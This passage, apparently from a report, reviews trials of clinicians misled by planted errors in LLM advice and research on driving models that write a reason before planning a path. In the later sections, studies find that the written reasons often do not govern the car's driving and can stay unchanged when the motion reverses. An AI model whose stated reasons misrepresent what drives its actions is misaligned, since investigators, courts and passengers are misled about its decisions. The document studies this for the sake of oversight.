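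Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from help the second group didn't get rather than harm from the errors. It also had no untrained group. The course may have reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

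In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning about AI advice on 72 physicians with AI training. All the physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half were also told how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests and, for each case, saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light based on the average verdict of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

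The lights showed the physician which recommendations to doubt, which clinicians in the other studies had struggled to work out from explanations. The lights gave no medical reasons. The method depends on the other models detecting the error. They may be worse at detecting a model's natural mistakes than errors that researchers insert, because language models can share misconceptions.

A hospital could also hide advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment on treating acute respiratory failure that randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a model's inaccurate predictions and 134 to a version that withheld them. Withholding the predictions restored part of the accuracy that clinicians had lost, but it also made them more likely to leave patients untreated who needed treatment. They may have taken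 the absence of a prediction as reassurance, which is also a danger when a sepsis alarm doesn't go off. Missed treatment increased only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice.

### What written cases leave out

Most of these experiments took place on a screen, away from patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks instead of a consultation in progress. A participant reading a case gets all the relevant facts at once and has nothing else to do. On a ward, results arrive one by one and colleagues interrupt, but the doctor can also examine the patient again, order another test or ask someone for help.

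These differences could make the experiments overstate or understate the harm from bad advice. In practice, a second test may expose bad advice before it does harm, but a tired doctor with ten other patients has less time to read an explanation than a volunteer does.

The average loss also depends on how often the model is wrong. In the two trials with planted errors, the model was wrong in half of the cases, which produced a large average loss. A hospital whose model was wrong in one case out of twenty would not see a loss that large. However, a doctor who has just seen nineteen correct recommendations may check the twentieth less carefully. The Tempe crash involved the same kind of complacency, which an experiment with six cases is too short to produce.

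Doctors may also stop looking at the advice, and then an explanation can't affect their decisions. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a working emergency department where doctors used an accurate AI tool less and less as their shifts went on.

One trial with real patients found no sign that doctors copied the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did hardly better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. But the notes would look the same if the doctors had largely ignored the chatbot. The researchers also did not plant errors, so the trial can't show how doctors would have handled bad advice.

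There is too little evidence from real care to settle the matter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies published by June 2025. Two of them measured combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, and doctors with a language model scored 4.9 points higher on average. But a new study's result would probably fall anywhere between 32 points worse and 41 points better. Wang and colleagues call for trials in several hospitals, during doctors' normal work.

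### Useless explanations or untrained users?

Jabbour's result may mean that explanations are a weak defence against wrong advice. Alternatively, heat maps may be poor explanations, and the clinicians may not have known how to read them.

Jabbour leans towards the second reading. She told Malcom and Smith that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". The heat maps in her study gave clinicians reason for serious doubt, since bone density is no sign of pneumonia. Clinicians know this, so either they paid little attention to the maps or they didn't realise that a strange map was a reason to distrust the rating. Training could plausibly help with both problems. The radiologists' results with different formats also suggest that some explanations work better than others, although part of the advantage came from better advice.

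That explanation fits the citation study less well. Its physicians were mostly experienced, they could read the passages without special training, and they had to judge every one. They still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the assistant's wrong answer. More training might have made them stricter, but a reader can't reliably detect an error when the evidence shown for it looks sound.

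How much an explanation helps therefore depends on the kind of error. An explanation may show that a model relied on an irrelevant shortcut, and clinicians could learn to spot this. When a model gives a plausible wrong answer with plausible reasons, clinicians need other information, such as a second opinion, another test or the model's error rate for similar patients.

Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by teaching half of a group of clinicians to interpret heat maps and then repeating Jabbour's experiment with the whole group. If the trained half recovered most of the 11 points, hospitals would have a good reason to pay for the training. None of the trials described here made that comparison.

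## Explanations given to drivers and passengers

How useful an explanation is on the road depends first on how much time there is to take it in, because the car keeps moving while its driver thinks. A physician who doubts a citation, by contrast, can stop and reread the passage.

### How far a car travels during a takeover

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a takeover period for Level 3 cars on motorways. When the car can't continue driving itself, it signals the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. It must make the signal more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops itself, but it must wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop unless there is a severe failure.

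At the regulation's top speed of 130 km/h, a car covers 36.1 metres a second, or 361 metres in the 10 seconds it waits for the driver to respond. For an event known in advance, such as reaching its motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. Braking at the usual limit of 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres (36.1² ÷ 8), so a car that holds its speed while it waits must make the request at least 524 metres before the exit.

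An emergency leaves much less time. The regulation treats a collision as imminent once braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent it. For a car travelling at 36.1 m/s (130 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, that point comes 130 metres away (36.1² ÷ 10). The car must then brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

| Situation | Speed | Distance | Time at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
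| Level 3 car waits for the driver to take over | 130 km/h | 361 m | 10 s |
| Level 3 car must start an emergency manoeuvre for a stationary obstacle | 130 km/h | 130 m | 3.6 s |
| Tesla's software detected the parked Tahoe in Key Largo | 100 km/h | 52 m | 1.9 s |

Saying "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes almost 3 seconds at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. In an emergency, a driver has time to respond to an alarm but not to listen to an explanation. If the driver has ten seconds, the car can give a short message, such as "lane closed ahead", which tells them where to look and may help them decide whether to brake or change lanes. Even then, the driver spends most of the time looking up, taking hold of the wheel and working out what the traffic is doing.

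A driver of a Level 2 car has no guaranteed takeover period, because they are supposed to be watching already. A separate UN regulation, No. 171, covers these cars and leaves responsibility with the driver. Explanations are most useful to this driver before danger arises. For example, a carmaker can explain before a journey that the system may not stop for a parked vehicle. A detailed account of why the car chose one path over another is mainly useful to investigators, who have months to study it.

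### Telling drivers what the car is doing, or why

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested short messages on 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically when, for example, a pedestrian stepped out. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" and a fourth heard nothing.

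Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Students who heard a reason also had a better opinion of the system. Hearing both was associated with the safest driving, but it left students feeling the most anxious, annoyed or frustrated.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which the car did not control. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The effect appeared in only one of six measures of safe driving. Collisions, speeding and missed stop signs did not differ significantly, so the result is evidence of steadier steering rather than fewer crashes. With about 16 students in each group, the experiment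 could easily have missed a difference in rare events such as collisions.

The mismatch between what drivers liked and how they drove matters for carmakers because they can survey preferences much more easily than they can measure safety. Ardent's picture study is another reason not to rely on stated preferences.

*Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation, includes two experiments in a real car on public roads and two in a simulator. Alerts before the car acted made drivers less anxious and more alert, but too much information overwhelmed them. University of Michigan researcher Lionel Robert found that explanations increase trust only if the car gives them before it acts, according to DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*.

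A car can give advance notice only of what its software has predicted, and Uber's software did not predict the Tempe collision in time.

### Detail that exposes mistakes

Passengers in a Level 4 taxi do not drive, so an explanation mainly affects how they feel about the ride. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three virtual reality rides of about four minutes each, in varying order. A voice announced what the car had detected and why it was stopping, moving off or changing lanes.

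On one ride, the announcements used vague terms, such as "vehicle" for every car, bicycle and motorbike, "road user" for every pedestrian and "traffic sign" for every traffic light, which hid any classification mistakes. On the other two rides, the announcements were specific and some were wrong. The car might call a pedestrian a cyclist or report that a green light was switched off. These mistakes never affected the driving, and the car obeyed the traffic rules throughout.

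After each ride, participants rated their feelings on a scale from 1 to 7. They could also press a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Ride | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague announcements | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.3 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.6 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.9 |

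Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with many mistakes than on the other two rides. They also felt less safe on it than on the ride with specific explanations and one mistake. They wanted to take over significantly more than on the ride with vague explanations, but not significantly more than on the other ride with specific explanations.

The ratings don't support the claim in the study's abstract that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe. The ratings of 4.89 and 4.93 were practically the same, and the difference was not significant. Passengers did complain that the vague announcements were unclear or badly timed.

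More detail can make people more anxious, which Omeiza and colleagues call a transparency paradox. The anxiety may have been reasonable, because a passenger who hears the car announce a pedestrian as a cyclist learns that it can misidentify people. One participant said the vague announcements made it seem that the car understood its surroundings better. Vague wording could create this impression however many mistakes the car was making, so the comfort it gave was not evidence of safety.

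Mistakes should worry a passenger more if they can affect how the car drives. In this experiment they could not, but in Tempe the car's repeated reclassification of Elaine Herzberg helped prevent it from predicting her path. Passengers can't tell which kind of mistake they are hearing. They can refuse to ride again or report the problem, but the operator is much better placed to investigate, so a taxi company should record every mistake even if it doesn't give passengers the details.

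Discomfort can be useful to someone supervising a Level 2 car. One of Omeiza's participants wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road, because incorrect announcements had made them doubt the car's decisions. Having to watch the road makes a taxi ride less enjoyable, but Uber needed Vasquez to do it. Vague wording would also remove the kind of clue that let people spot bad suggestions in Silva and colleagues' simulated car.

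Nobody has shown that the effect lasts, though. Omeiza's rides took four minutes, and a driver who hears a wrong announcement every day without consequence may learn to ignore all announcements.

### Models that write a reason before they drive

Omeiza's simulator generated its spoken explanations from templates, and the researchers edited them. Newer driving models write their own sentences. This approach goes back to collections of annotated driving videos such as BDD-X, which Jinkyu Kim and colleagues published in 2018. People watched the recordings and wrote down what the car was doing and why. They had not driven the car, so they inferred the driver's reasons from the scene. A model trained on their descriptions learns to write explanations that an observer would find sensible.

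NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a more recent system from the chip company. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning that it takes in camera images and produces both text and movement. It works in this order:

1. The model receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion.
2. It writes a short reason, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side".
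3. It plans a path for about the next six seconds, using the images, the motion and the sentence it has just written.

Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the sentence comes first, so it could influence the path. Whether it does is a separate question.

NVIDIA was dissatisfied with the reasons for driving decisions in earlier datasets. Some, such as advice to be cautious, were too vague to imply any action. Others named irrelevant causes, such as sunny weather, or events later in the video that the driver could not have known about. The company built a new dataset, partly by hand and partly by machine, in which each reason links something already visible to a specific driving decision.

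After this training, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores rewarded reasoning that another AI model judged to be good, and agreement between the reason and the path. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that agreement improved by 37%. On difficult cases, the system planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only a path. It needed 99 milliseconds from input to output, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 3.6 metres. This is fast enough for the model to write its reason before the car has to act, but people in the car would not have time to read the reason and object.

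Such models are now commercial products. NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super on 4 August 2026 under a licence that lets carmakers adapt and sell it, according to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*. The model produces a path, a chain of reasoning and a statement of driving intent, which NVIDIA says will help developers check its decisions. Daws (2026) reported in *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* that Motional, a self-driving car company, had worked with MIT on a system that explains a car's decisions in real time.

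NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced a smaller version in November, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which writes a reason only when one is needed. This saves computing power during routine driving but leaves gaps in the record. NVIDIA trained it using AlpaJudge, a model that scores reasoning in line with human ratings. People can rate an explanation highly because it fits the scene, even if the car would have done the same without it.

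### Does the car act on what it writes?

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested the link by training several versions of the same model, each with something left out, using about 50,000 examples from real drives. The language model GPT-4.1 had written the reasons after seeing the path the human driver took, so it was explaining a known outcome. The table shows how well each version planned the next three seconds, with higher scores being better.

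| What the model had | Planning score |
|---|---|
| Camera images, reasoning, and data on its motion and route | 92.56 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.58 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.92 |
| Camera images and reasoning only | 54.56 |

The version with no camera images and no reasoning did as well as the full model. It had learned to continue from the car's recent motion. When Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the full model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, the model's score stayed nearly the same, at 92.39.

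They also mirrored the recorded motion, so a car that had been drifting left appeared to have drifted right. The planned path changed direction accordingly. In every example they inspected, the text still gave correct reasons for the original direction.

These results are partly due to the test. Most cars continue what they were doing over three seconds, so a model can score well without using images of the road. A harder test might make the images and the reasoning matter more. Still, anyone who saw only the high score and the sensible text would have misunderstood how the model worked.

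Song and colleagues mostly studied models they had trained themselves. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models that other developers had released, including two from NVIDIA. They kept the images the same, changed the text and measured how far the planned path moved. "Nudge left", for example, became "Nudge right". Since any rewording might disturb a model slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

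effect of the meaning = movement after a changed decision − movement after a paraphrase

They compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. In a separate test with unedited text, they checked whether a model that wrote "left" or "right" planned a path that ended on that side.

| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of rewriting the decision | Path ended on the stated side |
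|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 7% | About 0% | Too few cases |
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

The percentages in the two middle columns are shares of the effect of blanking the cameras. ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes.

AutoVLA usually drove in the direction its text indicated, but deleting the text affected its path more than changing the decision stated in it did. So agreement between the text and the driving is weak evidence that the text is faithful. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could produce both the word "left" and the left turn without either causing the other.

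The NVIDIA models had the opposite problem. A false decision could shift their paths, but the direction stated in their own text predicted where the path ended no better than chance. Alpamayo-1.5 differs from the released Alpamayo-R1 only in its additional reinforcement learning, which seems to have made its path more sensitive to the text but the stated direction no more reliable.

The left-right test may underrate these models because it used only the end of the path, so a car that moved left around a truck on a right-hand bend could count as having gone right. But the median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were 1 centimetre apart, compared with 7 metres for AutoVLA on another set of scenes.

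A car should not always follow the text it generates to explain its driving. If the text wrongly describes the road as clear but the cameras show a child, the car should act on the camera images. A planned path that depends little on the text may therefore be safer, but the text then poorly explains why the car took that path.

Manalu and colleagues edited the images to remove objects, such as a stopped truck, that were given as reasons in the models' explanations. Three of the models then wrote new explanations, none of which referred to the removed object as if it were still there. But the new path did not always match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while its path stayed almost the same.

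### The text as evidence after a crash

An investigator could use such text mainly as a record of what the model wrote at a particular moment. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian, and its log from two seconds earlier contains "slow down for the pedestrian entering the road". The object-removal results give some reason to think that the model had detected the pedestrian in the images. The sentence would not prove that the car slowed down or, if it did, that the pedestrian was the cause. The speed and brake data would show whether the car slowed down.

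If the log didn't mention something, that would be even weaker evidence of whether the model had detected it. The Alpamayo models in the tests generated only one sentence for each decision, so they could leave out something they had detected. A model like Alpamayo 2 Edge may generate no text.

Investigators and courts should rely first on the sensor logs, and give the car's written explanation more weight where the logs support it. The Tempe investigators could follow the software's changing classifications of Herzberg to the tenth of a second. They would have learned much less from a line such as "keep lane, since no critical agent needs attention". Such a line could also have misled a jury, because a fluent sentence is easier to follow than a table of sensor readings. A manufacturer might use a plausible explanation to defend a bad manoeuvre, and an injured person's lawyer might treat a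 mention of a pedestrian as an admission that the system had predicted the collision.

Investigators could test whether the model's written explanation accounts for a crash. They could run the same model on the images from the crash, change the explanation or remove a pedestrian from the images, and see whether the car's path changes. If the path stays the same whatever the explanation says, the explanation does not account for the crash. These models involve some randomness, so investigators would have to reproduce the original settings or repeat the run many times.

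KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that NVIDIA published the trained Alpamayo 1 model and the code to run it, but not its 80,000 hours of training data or its training recipe. An outside investigator could therefore test how the model responds to a scene, but would struggle to find out what in its training led to that response.

The test also requires the car to have saved its camera images, its motion data, the text of its explanation and the exact software version. Regulation 157 requires a recorder but does not require it to store the images. Unless the manufacturer keeps them voluntarily, an investigator may have the car's stated reason but no way to check it.
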